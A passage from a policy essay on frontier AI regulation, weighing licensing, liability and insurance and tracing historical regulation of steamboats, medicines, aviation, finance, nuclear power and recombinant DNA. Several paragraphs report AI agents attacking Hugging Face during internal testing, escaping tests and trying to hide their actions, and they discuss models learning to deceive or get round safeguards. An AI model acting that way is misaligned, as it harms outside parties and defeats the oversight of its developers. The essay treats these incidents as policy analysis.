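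Training a frontier model requires a large data centre. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip more than 3,000 years, and 10,000 chips about four months. A developer that moved abroad would have to find another large data centre, and Congress could still make supervision a condition of selling to Americans.

Koonin's point is stronger for models slightly behind the frontier. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the models anyone can obtain are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, licensing the best models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example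 by finding security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. But a few months' delay could help a hospital that was still repairing its systems, so the two policies can work together.

### Rules that come too early

Legislators who regulate a new technology must sort it into categories, and later inventions may not fit them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all AI in hiring as "high-risk", a label that could cover both a program that rejects applicants and one that merely converts their scanned documents to text. A law that classes every decision as either automated or human might also discourage companies from combining the two, for example by having staff check a sample of automated decisions.

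"AI as Normal Technology" compares the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully think about an industrial future but could not have predicted electricity or computers. A legal scholar who reviewed the paper in the online journal Jotwell concludes from this comparison that AI safety laws written now would address the wrong problems.

Like the speed of AI progress, this counts mainly against detailed rules. Narayanan and Kapoor say their examples are not arguments against regulation, and describe a case in which rules helped a new industry. The law on small drones was unclear until the FAA issued rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly because people knew what they were allowed to do.

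Thierer worries more about how early rules affect competition. In his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* in September 2025, he quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful". If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $100 million, but 0.2 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he wants Congress to override state rules on frontier laboratories and models, and a working group led by federal standards officials to settle other conflicts between state and federal policy.

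Exemptions like California's ease this burden, but licensing could still leave customers with fewer models to choose from. Narayanan and Kapoor see a safety risk in that, because if many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill much more drastic than a licence. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman replied in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill would give the government unprecedented control over technology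 and speech. They also cited a forecast that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. These are serious objections to an indefinite pause but much weaker ones to audits or a three-month review, which would let most of that investment continue.

Some free-market writers now see room for a federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to push Congress towards light rules that still deal with the main concerns.

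How light those rules should be depends partly on whether hacking by AI agents is a concrete, near-term threat, which Thierer's principle treats as an exception. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, warns that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (November 2026) argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping measures than alarmed observers suppose. Its authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

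### Harm before anyone uses the product

The electricity analogy can also support stricter rules. Electricity itself isn't licensed, but a company needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor because an accident could hurt people who never use its power. A frontier model can also do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so no regulator of medicine, aviation or lending was responsible for overseeing them.

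In 2025, Kierans and colleagues described risks that arise before an AI model is released. Thieves might steal the model. A company might also use its most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build their successors, with less and less human oversight and where regulators can't see it. Rules on how AI is used work well for a program that ranks job applicants, because the danger comes from using it to hire people. But the underlying model may learn to deceive people or get round safeguards while it is still being trained.

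In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how developers govern themselves, but they still don't propose licences. They also take some comfort from the loss of control incidents, because people noticed the agents' behaviour while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

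That is reassuring only if later models give similar warnings. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes several of the pair's assumptions. For example, it denies that developers can keep advanced AI safe by restricting what it can do, without also making sure it has the right goals.

Kapoor and Narayanan's test for government action leaves room for stricter rules on internal testing. In their May 2026 essay, they call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 the following month did all three to some degree. A law that let inspectors into developers' testing operations would look far more ordinary, because agents have already broken into other companies' systems,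 the developer is responsible for its own tests, and Congress would have voted on the law.

Koonin would adopt some of this approach. He would require developers to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. He also sees "genuine merit" in bank-style examiners who could require changes before a problem became a public crisis. Such examiners would provide a form of continuous supervision and give American officials more power over developers than any state law does now.

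### Making developers pay

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has lent support to the idea even though his company had been attacked. Two months after the attack, he said existing laws on cyberattacks probably suffice if officials adapt and enforce them, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) in the conservative outlet Townhall.

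Liability is attractive because no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. The developer decides how much to spend on safety and pays the victims if it spends too little. But proving a case is difficult. Experts at a congressional panel explained that a negligence claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). A victim might also claim that the model was a defective product, if a court accepted that it was a product. Responsibility is especially unclear when a user orders an agent to do wrong, or when several people have modified an open model. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct.

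Under an older doctrine, strict liability, courts can make a company pay for harm caused by an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, however careful the company was. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* suggests applying the doctrine to agents that escape during tests. Among other factors, a court would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether the activity was common, and whether reasonable care could have removed the risk. The last factor could defeat a claim over the Hugging Face attack, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods would have prevented it. If they are right, a victim would do better to sue for negligence.

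Even clear law may not deter a developer enough. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions that determine whether liability or prior rules will work better:

- **Who knows the risk.** Liability works better when firms understand their risks better than officials do. Developers usually know far more about their own models, but a security agency may know more about what terrorists could do with them. Neither may know about an ability that nobody has tested for.
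- **Whether the firm can pay.** A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of damages is too weak when the harm could exceed its assets.
- **Whether anyone would sue.** Firms may escape a lawsuit if the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or costs each victim too little to justify a claim. A company that has been hacked may not know whose model did it, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI identified its own agents.
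- **What the system costs to run.** Courts need to act only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas regulators must check careful firms as well as careless ones. But there are few frontier developers. Six teams of 15 to 20 examiners, the size the Federal Reserve once used for each of the largest banks, would need only 90 to 120 people.

Liability looks adequate for ordinary harms, such as a faulty agent losing a customer's money, because the developer can pay and the customer knows whom to sue. After a catastrophe, the developer might not have enough assets to pay the damages. That is a strong reason to set rules in advance, especially if nobody could trace the harm back to the developer's model.

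### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion would reduce the chance to 0.5 percent. This would lower society's expected loss by $5 billion but the developer's by only $1 billion, because the developer can lose no more than its assets.

| Billions of dollars | Society | Developer |
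|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected loss at 1 percent | 10 | 2 |
| Expected loss at 0.5 percent | 5 | 1 |
| Benefit of the precaution | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of the precaution | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit minus cost | 3 | −1 |

Society gains $5 billion from a precaution that costs $2 billion, but the developer saves only $1 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution. Strict liability or larger damages would make no difference, because a company that can't pay $1 trillion can't pay $2 trillion. The developer would need at least $400 billion at stake to justify the precaution, since 0.5 percent of that is $2 billion.

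A defender of liability could answer that the largest developers now have more than that to lose. If OpenAI reached the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking, and its owners bore the full cost of a $1 trillion judgment, the precaution would save them $5 billion in expected losses, so they should pay for it. But owners would still spend too little if the possible harm far exceeded what they could lose. If the harm were $10 trillion, society would gain $50 billion from halving the risk, while owners with $1.4 trillion at stake would spend no more than $7 billion.

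### How nuclear law deals with the same problem

A bad reactor accident could also cost more than the plant's owner has. The Price-Anderson Act therefore requires American operators to buy insurance, which since 2024 has meant about $500 million for each large plant. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, the insurance and contributions come to about $16 billion, and the industry's liability is limited to that total.

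The law also makes it easier for victims to sue. After a serious release of radioactivity, an American nuclear operator gives up most of its usual defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Many other countries make the operator alone liable, whoever caused the accident. Kierans and colleagues note that operators also remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operator's security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay if thieves stole a poorly protected model and used it in an attack.

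The shared fund gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, but prevention still depends on licensing and inspection. The fund is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

The panel that Keith reported on discussed mandatory AI insurance modelled on the act. Such insurance could change the developer's decision in the example above. If the developer had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so spending $2 billion on the precaution would cut the premium by $5 billion. The insurer would have to check that the precaution was real, and might therefore demand the kind of access to the company that a bank examiner has.

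It would be hard to find anyone to sell such a policy. Industry estimates have put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, below $1 trillion. Six developers with $200 billion each could cover the loss together, but they would have to give up five-sixths of everything they owned. The government would probably have to cover most of the risk, as it implicitly does for nuclear power, and taxpayers would then have a financial reason to want inspectors at the developers.

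## Technologies regulated after disasters

In the United States, strict federal rules for steamboats, medicines and finance came after people had died or lost their savings. This history is the best evidence that regulation of frontier AI will catch up with that of other industries. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007) call the usual account of how such rules arise the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event reveals what an unregulated market can do, the public becomes angry, and elected officials respond with a law. The narrative is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation mainly serves the industries it covers.

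Carpenter and Sin study the American drug law of 1938, which is a good test because the bill had been before Congress for four years when the disaster happened. Steamboats are an even better place to start, since Congress regulated them three times, each time after a famous wreck.

### Steamboats

Robert Fulton's steamboat, usually called the Clermont, began carrying passengers between New York and Albany in 1807. Within a few decades steamboats dominated travel on the Ohio and the Mississippi. Passengers preferred fast boats, so captains raced each other, and some engineers held down the safety valve to raise the pressure. If a boiler split, much of the hot water inside turned at once to steam, which takes up more than a thousand times as much space, and the explosion could wreck the boat.

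Congress considered bills on boiler safety starting in 1824. The Treasury also paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. In 1836 the institute submitted a report with a draft law, which Congress didn't pass.

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded just after it left the dock in Cincinnati. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers were dead or missing, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI. In June, the steamship Pulaski exploded off North Carolina, killing roughly 100 more people. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act on 7 July, 73 days after the Moselle disaster.

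The Act required owners to obtain a certificate from an inspector, so on paper it was a form of prior approval. But it didn't define a safe boiler or explain how to test one, and it required only "suitable" lifeboats, so each inspector applied his own standard. Local federal judges chose the inspectors, although few judges knew anything about steam engines. Most people who did know worked in the trade, and the Act barred anyone with a financial interest in building the boats from serving as an inspector. Congress also relied on liability. In a lawsuit, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose misconduct cost lives could go to prison for manslaughter.

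In 1848 the Patent Office counted 233 steamboat explosions since 1816, about seven a year, which had killed about 2,560 people. The count was probably incomplete, and nobody recorded the number of journeys, so we can't use it to work out the risk to a passenger or whether the 1838 Act reduced that risk. But passengers were still dying in large numbers ten years after it passed.

The steamboat Henry Clay burned on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, after racing a rival earlier that day. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. It probably had a valid certificate, which would mean an inspector had accepted two lifeboats as enough. A jury later acquitted the surviving officers of manslaughter, so the criminal penalties in the 1838 Act didn't work here either.

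Congress passed a much stronger law on 30 August, 33 days after the fire. It could move so quickly because Senator John Davis of Massachusetts already had a bill before the Senate. The new Act dealt with the vague parts of the old one:

- It listed the materials that builders could use for boilers and limited the working pressure.
- Inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test, in which they filled it with cold water and pumped up the pressure. Cold water hardly expands when it escapes, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding.
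- Pilots and engineers needed a licence, and had to show that they were competent.
- Passenger boats had to carry specified numbers of lifeboats, life preservers and fire extinguishers.

It is hard to say how many lives the Act saved. *Boiler Wrecks* says the Act "undoubtedly" made steamboats safer, but the book it cites for accidents between 1852 and 1871 came out in 1846. The historian John G. Burke, who had better evidence, credited the Act in a 1966 article with a large fall in deaths in the following years. Railways were also taking passengers from the rivers by then, so some of the fall may reflect fewer people on the boats.

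The new law still depended on local inspectors with no single agency in charge of them. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. Its crew had persuaded a boilermaker to patch a damaged boiler when he wanted to do a fuller repair. It was also carrying several times its legal limit of 376 people. Most of those on board were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the total number on board range from under 2,000 in the official records to nearly 2,600. An official count at the time put the dead at 1,547, but a later historian, whose figure *Boiler Wrecks* uses, concluded that probably more than 1,700 died. Either number makes it the deadliest maritime disaster in American history.

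In February 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service. It could write safety rules, license officers, investigate accidents and limit the number of passengers, and its inspectors had to meet the same qualifications everywhere. The Coast Guard now does this work. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, steamboat safety needed no massive reform after 1871. But in 1904 the excursion steamer General Slocum caught fire in New York, and more than 1,000 people died. A federal inspector had passed the ship's rotten life preservers a few weeks earlier.

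Congress didn't always act faster after deadlier disasters. The Sultana killed more than 20 times as many people as the Henry Clay, but Congress took almost six years to pass the next major law, compared with 33 days after the Henry Clay. One reason is that the Sultana's victims were mostly ordinary soldiers, at the end of a war that had killed hundreds of thousands. The explosion also came less than two weeks after the murder of President Lincoln, which filled the newspapers. The Henry Clay burned close to New York City, and its victims included a former mayor and Andrew Jackson Downing, the country's best-known landscape designer. Several deadlier wrecks between 1847 and 1852 had attracted less attention.

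### Medicines

Congress regulated vaccines and antitoxins before it regulated ordinary medicines. In 1901 a diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus killed 13 children in St. Louis, and nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 passed with little debate. This first law was already strong, because it required manufacturers to hold a federal licence and let officials inspect their premises.

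The first general law on medicines, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, was weaker and came from a long campaign rather than a single disaster. Members of Congress had introduced more than 100 food and drug bills since 1879, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meatpacking plants, helped the 1906 bill pass. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* describes three rival explanations for the growth of federal regulation in this period, only one of which is concern for the public interest.

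Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had led the campaign, expected the law to work by persuasion. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) explains that he imagined chemists telling makers about impurities in their products, which the makers would then correct. But the Act didn't require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that its ban on false labels didn't cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress extended the ban to these claims in 1912, but only if prosecutors could prove that the seller intended to defraud.

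That was difficult, and the maker of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes, was tried under the amended law and acquitted. The FDA put the product in a travelling exhibition known as the Chamber of Horrors. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, the display showed letters from grateful Banbar customers beside their death certificates.

A much larger disaster had no effect on the law. In 1930 thousands of Americans became partly paralysed after drinking Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine popular during Prohibition because it was mostly alcohol. Two Boston businessmen had adulterated it with an industrial chemical. They received fines and probation, though one later went to prison. An association of victims, which claimed 30,000 members, asked for federal compensation but got none. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a study of the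 episode, explains that neighbours and even some victims thought the victims had brought it on themselves.

The campaign for a new drug law began in 1933 without a disaster. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, had read popular books about the failures of the 1906 Act and asked for a replacement. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill that June. The bill then spent five years in Congress while drug makers, food companies and publishers fought over its terms.

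In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. He checked the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance, but the company didn't test it on animals or look up the solvent. The FDA recovered most of the 240 gallons the company had shipped, but it had legal grounds to do so only because the product was called an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions that contain alcohol.

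Counts of the dead vary. A 1938 article reported at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 105, including 34 children, and USP, which sets standards for medicines, gives 107.

### What the 1937 deaths changed

According to the FDA's own history, public outcry after the deaths reshaped the bill's drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. The evidence that it reshaped the provisions is strong, and much of it comes from David Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the original bill. Cavers recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the drafters in 1933 kept the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after a product was on sale. He thought licensing would have protected consumers much better, but he believed Congress would never have accepted it and doubted that the science was ready.

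The deaths made prior approval of new drugs uncontroversial within a few months. Copeland introduced a separate bill to stop companies from selling a new drug until officials had found it safe, and the Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate. Congress then put a similar clause, from a House bill, into the main Act.

There is less evidence that the deaths saved the bill as a whole. Cavers says there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass, and the Senate had approved a version in March 1937, about seven months before the deaths. He also says the public hardly noticed the bill. In five years the New York Times seems to have put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Newspapers earned a lot from medicine advertisements, and Cavers suspected that this was why they gave the bill so little coverage.

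Cavers admitted that he was a biased judge. He also counted only stories about the bill, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. The House had failed to act on the Senate's version in 1937 but passed its own in June 1938, so the deaths may well have hastened the vote. Even without the disaster, Congress would probably have passed a drug law, but later and without the clause on new drugs.

The disaster made little difference to the rest of the bill. The FDA had wanted to police drug advertising, but Congress left that to the Federal Trade Commission, as many makers of patent medicines preferred. The last major fight, in the summer of 1938, was over insecticide residues on apples. Growers feared strict limits and persuaded a House committee to let any district court block the government's rules. The secretary of agriculture replied that keeping the old law would be better than passing the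 bill in that form. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, and President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

For the disaster to change the law, someone also had to argue that the law was at fault. Massengill had broken only a labelling rule, so people could have blamed one careless company. In its report to Congress, the government blamed the law as well and recommended licensing new drugs. According to Reason's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Carpenter's later book on the FDA documents how the agency's officials used such opportunities to extend their influence.

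### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1938 Act left the FDA in a weak position. A company could sell a new drug unless the agency refused it, as CEI's *Dying for Regulatory Reform* explains, so a slow review favoured the company. According to an article in the Cato Institute's online archive, nobody effectively supervised drug tests, including those on people.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. In 1961 he introduced a bill to lower prices and require proof that drugs worked. The bill was at risk of failing by the summer of 1962, when the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in western Europe.

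President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962, 87 days after the article. They required the FDA's positive approval before sale, evidence of effectiveness, and consent from people in trials. They no longer included Kefauver's main proposals on prices. Thalidomide was an effective sedative that did harm through its side effects, but Congress used the scandal about its safety to pass a rule on effectiveness that Kefauver had already wanted.

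Britain responded to thalidomide by setting up a Committee on Safety of Drugs and a system for doctors to report side effects on yellow cards. An American law does not protect patients in countries with weaker oversight. In 2022 more than 300 children died in Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia after taking cough syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol and a related chemical, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

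### Aviation

Aviation got a federal regulator early because the industry asked for one. The first scheduled airline service began in Florida in 1914. In the early 1920s many pilots flew from town to town selling rides in old military aircraft, and their crashes frightened customers and insurers. Manufacturers and airmail companies thought federal standards would make flying respectable. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, remarked that it was unusual for an industry to want regulation.

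The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers that year, so they had far more customers to gain than to lose. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already have hundreds of millions of users without a government certificate.

Later aviation laws better fit the idea that disasters lead to regulation. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. Copeland, who was still trying to pass his drug bill, led a Senate inquiry that blamed the Commerce Department's navigation aids. The department also investigated accidents, so it had been judging its own work. In 1938 Congress moved aviation to a new agency with a separate safety board. The airlines supported this law too, partly because it controlled fares and limited competition on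 their routes.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers didn't keep aircraft apart, and all 128 people on board died. Congress paid for more radar, but civil and military controllers continued to work separately. In April and May 1958 two more airliners collided with military jets, and about 60 people died. The day after the second collision, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create a single aviation agency, now the FAA, and President Eisenhower signed it in August.

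### Finance

Brokers were trading shares in New York by 1792, but Congress passed no general law on selling them until 1933. After the crash of October 1929, American shares lost almost nine-tenths of their value in less than three years. Even so, Congress passed the law only after Franklin Roosevelt had replaced Hoover as president and Senate hearings had exposed how banks sold worthless securities to their customers.

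The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies to register new shares and publish accurate information about them, but federal officials didn't judge whether the shares were a good investment. Several states already let officials refuse unfair offerings, and Congress chose not to copy them. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce the rules and oversee exchanges and brokers. The commission has gained many powers, but it still doesn't decide whether a share is worth buying. A disclosure law can therefore last for generations without becoming a system of prior approval.

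About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many depositors lost their savings. The Banking Act of June 1933 created federal deposit insurance, an idea that had appeared in about 150 bills since 1886. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. The insurance stopped many panics, but failures also fell because the government had closed some of the weakest banks in 1933.

The next major law came after the financial crisis of 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September of that year, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later. The act required stress tests for large banks and gave regulators new powers over financial firms that weren't banks. In 2018, Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the act's strictest rules.

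### How long regulation took

In the table, a law has "real powers" if it let federal officials enforce specific standards or stop an unsafe product or practice. The table leaves out narrow early laws, such as the 1848 law on inspecting imported drugs.

| Technology | First commercial use | First national statute | First law with real powers | Years from first use to real powers | Event before that law |
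|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1838 | 1852 | 45 | Henry Clay fire |
| Diphtheria antitoxin | 1895 | 1902 | 1902 | 7 | Deaths of 22 children from contaminated antitoxin and vaccine |
| Other medicines | Before 1800 | 1906 | 1938 | More than 138 | Elixir Sulfanilamide |
| Aviation | 1914 | 1926 | 1926 | 12 | No single disaster |
| Share trading | 1792 | 1933 | 1934 | 142 | Crash of 1929 |

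Some of the dates are matters of judgment. If steamboat regulation became serious only with the central service of 1871, for example, the lag was 64 years. The longest lags also reflect the state of the federal government more than the nature of the products. In 1800 it had few officials and a narrow view of its own powers, so nobody expected it to inspect medicines. Antitoxins and aircraft arrived when the government was larger, and both came under serious regulation within 12 years.

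The lags vary too widely to support a forecast. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the antitoxin lag would bring real powers over frontier AI in 2029, the aviation lag in 2034 and the steamboat lag in 2067. Congress also took 14 years to replace its weak first steamboat law with a strong one, and 32 years to do the same for medicines. The table includes only technologies that ended up with a regulator, so it can show how regulation happened but not how often dangerous technologies are regulated.

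### Why some disasters produce laws

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have been working on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A major law becomes possible when the three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. People who have spent years promoting a proposal, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, watch for a problem they can attach it to.

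Thomas Birkland developed the part of the theory that deals with disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that affects a particular place or group of people. Politicians and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so an industry has little chance to keep it quiet. He called such events "potential" because many don't focus anyone's attention for long.

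Birkland found that a disaster's effect on policy depended on who was ready to use it. Bills on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Environmental groups campaigned on the accident, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did far more damage but led to much less policy debate, because no comparable movement was campaigning for better preparation.

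The theory fits the laws that passed quickly well. Davis had a steamboat bill before the Henry Clay burned, Copeland had a drug bill before the elixir poisonings, and Kefauver had one before Americans heard of thalidomide. Each disaster led to a law within nine months. The Jamaica ginger poisonings came three years before Tugwell's bill and led to no law. After the 1929 crash, legislation passed only once an election had changed the politics.

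It also explains why most disasters don't lead to new regulation. If the Patent Office's count is right, steamboats exploded 233 times between 1816 and 1848, and Congress passed one significant safety law in that time. Even within one industry, disasters explain only some of the turning points in regulation. *Diagnosing Policy Dynamics* (Stores, 2009) divides American drug regulation since 1906 into five periods. Those that start in 1938 and 1962 follow disasters, but the one that starts in 1992 is about giving the public easier access to medicines.

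The weakness of the theory is that people usually identify a policy window after a law has passed. If Congress had acted on Jamaica ginger, historians could have explained the law by the size of the disaster and the public's interest in dangerous medicines. A fair test would require predicting which events will produce a law. The cases here suggest some things to look for, such as whether a bill is ready, whether the victims attract sympathy, and whether people blame the law or only the company. But these cases also suggested the theory, so they can't confirm it.

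The theory implies that the frontier AI bills already before Congress matter more than their chances of passing this year suggest, because legislators would probably start from one of them after a disaster. The leading House bill relies on audits and reports, but Congress might go further. In 1937 the drug bill didn't require approval before sale either, and Congress added that requirement within nine months of the deaths.

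## Technologies regulated early, late or never

Studies of how regulation begins usually start from industries that now have a strong regulator, such as steamboats, medicines and aviation. This makes disasters seem more likely to lead to regulation than they are. Suppose 100 technologies each cause a serious disaster, and Congress then passes strict laws on 30 of those technologies. It also passes strict laws on 10 technologies that never had a disaster. Someone who studied only the 40 regulated technologies would find that 75 percent had a disaster first. But only 30 percent of the disasters led to a strict law, which is the relevant figure for forecasting whether a frontier AI disaster would lead to one.

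Those numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has a full list of dangerous technologies and what became of them. A partial remedy is to look at technologies that were regulated before an accident and at others that went unregulated for decades.

### Nuclear energy

The American government controlled nuclear energy before there was an industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a virtual monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), mainly to protect military secrets. A second act in 1954 let private companies into the industry, but required them to get the AEC's permission to build a reactor and to run it. No company therefore had an unlicensed reactor business to lose when licensing began.

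Officials opened nuclear power to companies largely because they feared falling behind other countries. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, quotes an AEC commissioner who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The 1954 act gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker, the official historian of the agency that later took over the third job, thinks the three jobs were in many respects incompatible.

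A case from 1956 shows why. A group of power companies wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run there safely. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, but the public was not harmed.

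Congress reacted to the dispute in 1957 by making the advisers' reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. Its staff had also considered making a separate agency responsible for safety, but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit enough qualified people. Congress split the AEC in October 1974, after 20 years in which companies had needed approval from an agency that was also trying to get reactors built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

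The first nuclear energy act came a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the technology could do, so nuclear energy is only a partial example of regulation without a disaster. The government had also invented the technology, owned the fuel and kept the technical data secret. By contrast, private companies developed frontier AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people, so licensing it would take away a freedom that developers and their customers already have.

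### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they took precautions before anyone had been hurt. Some feared they might accidentally make a germ more infectious or resistant to antibiotics. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and in 1974 an academy panel called on researchers to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that work could continue if laboratories matched their precautions to the suspected risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines. Experiments with harmless organisms needed only an ordinary laboratory, while the most dangerous experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing.

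The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research at first bound only researchers who took NIH money, but other federal agencies soon imposed them on the scientists they funded. Sources disagree about whether companies were also compelled to comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies compelled private laboratories to do so, while *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, says most companies complied voluntarily. Johnson's account is more convincing, because a bill introduced in 1980 would have made companies outside the guidelines notify the government of their work. The bill would have had little purpose if agencies were already policing those companies.

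Congress was widely expected to go further. In 1977 the Environmental Law Reporter described a near-consensus that some federal law would eventually control the research, and Time's *Doomsday* called the legislation "impending". Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, including proposals to license laboratories and to ban the research until its risks had been assessed. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some members wanted heavy penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had passed its own ordinance.

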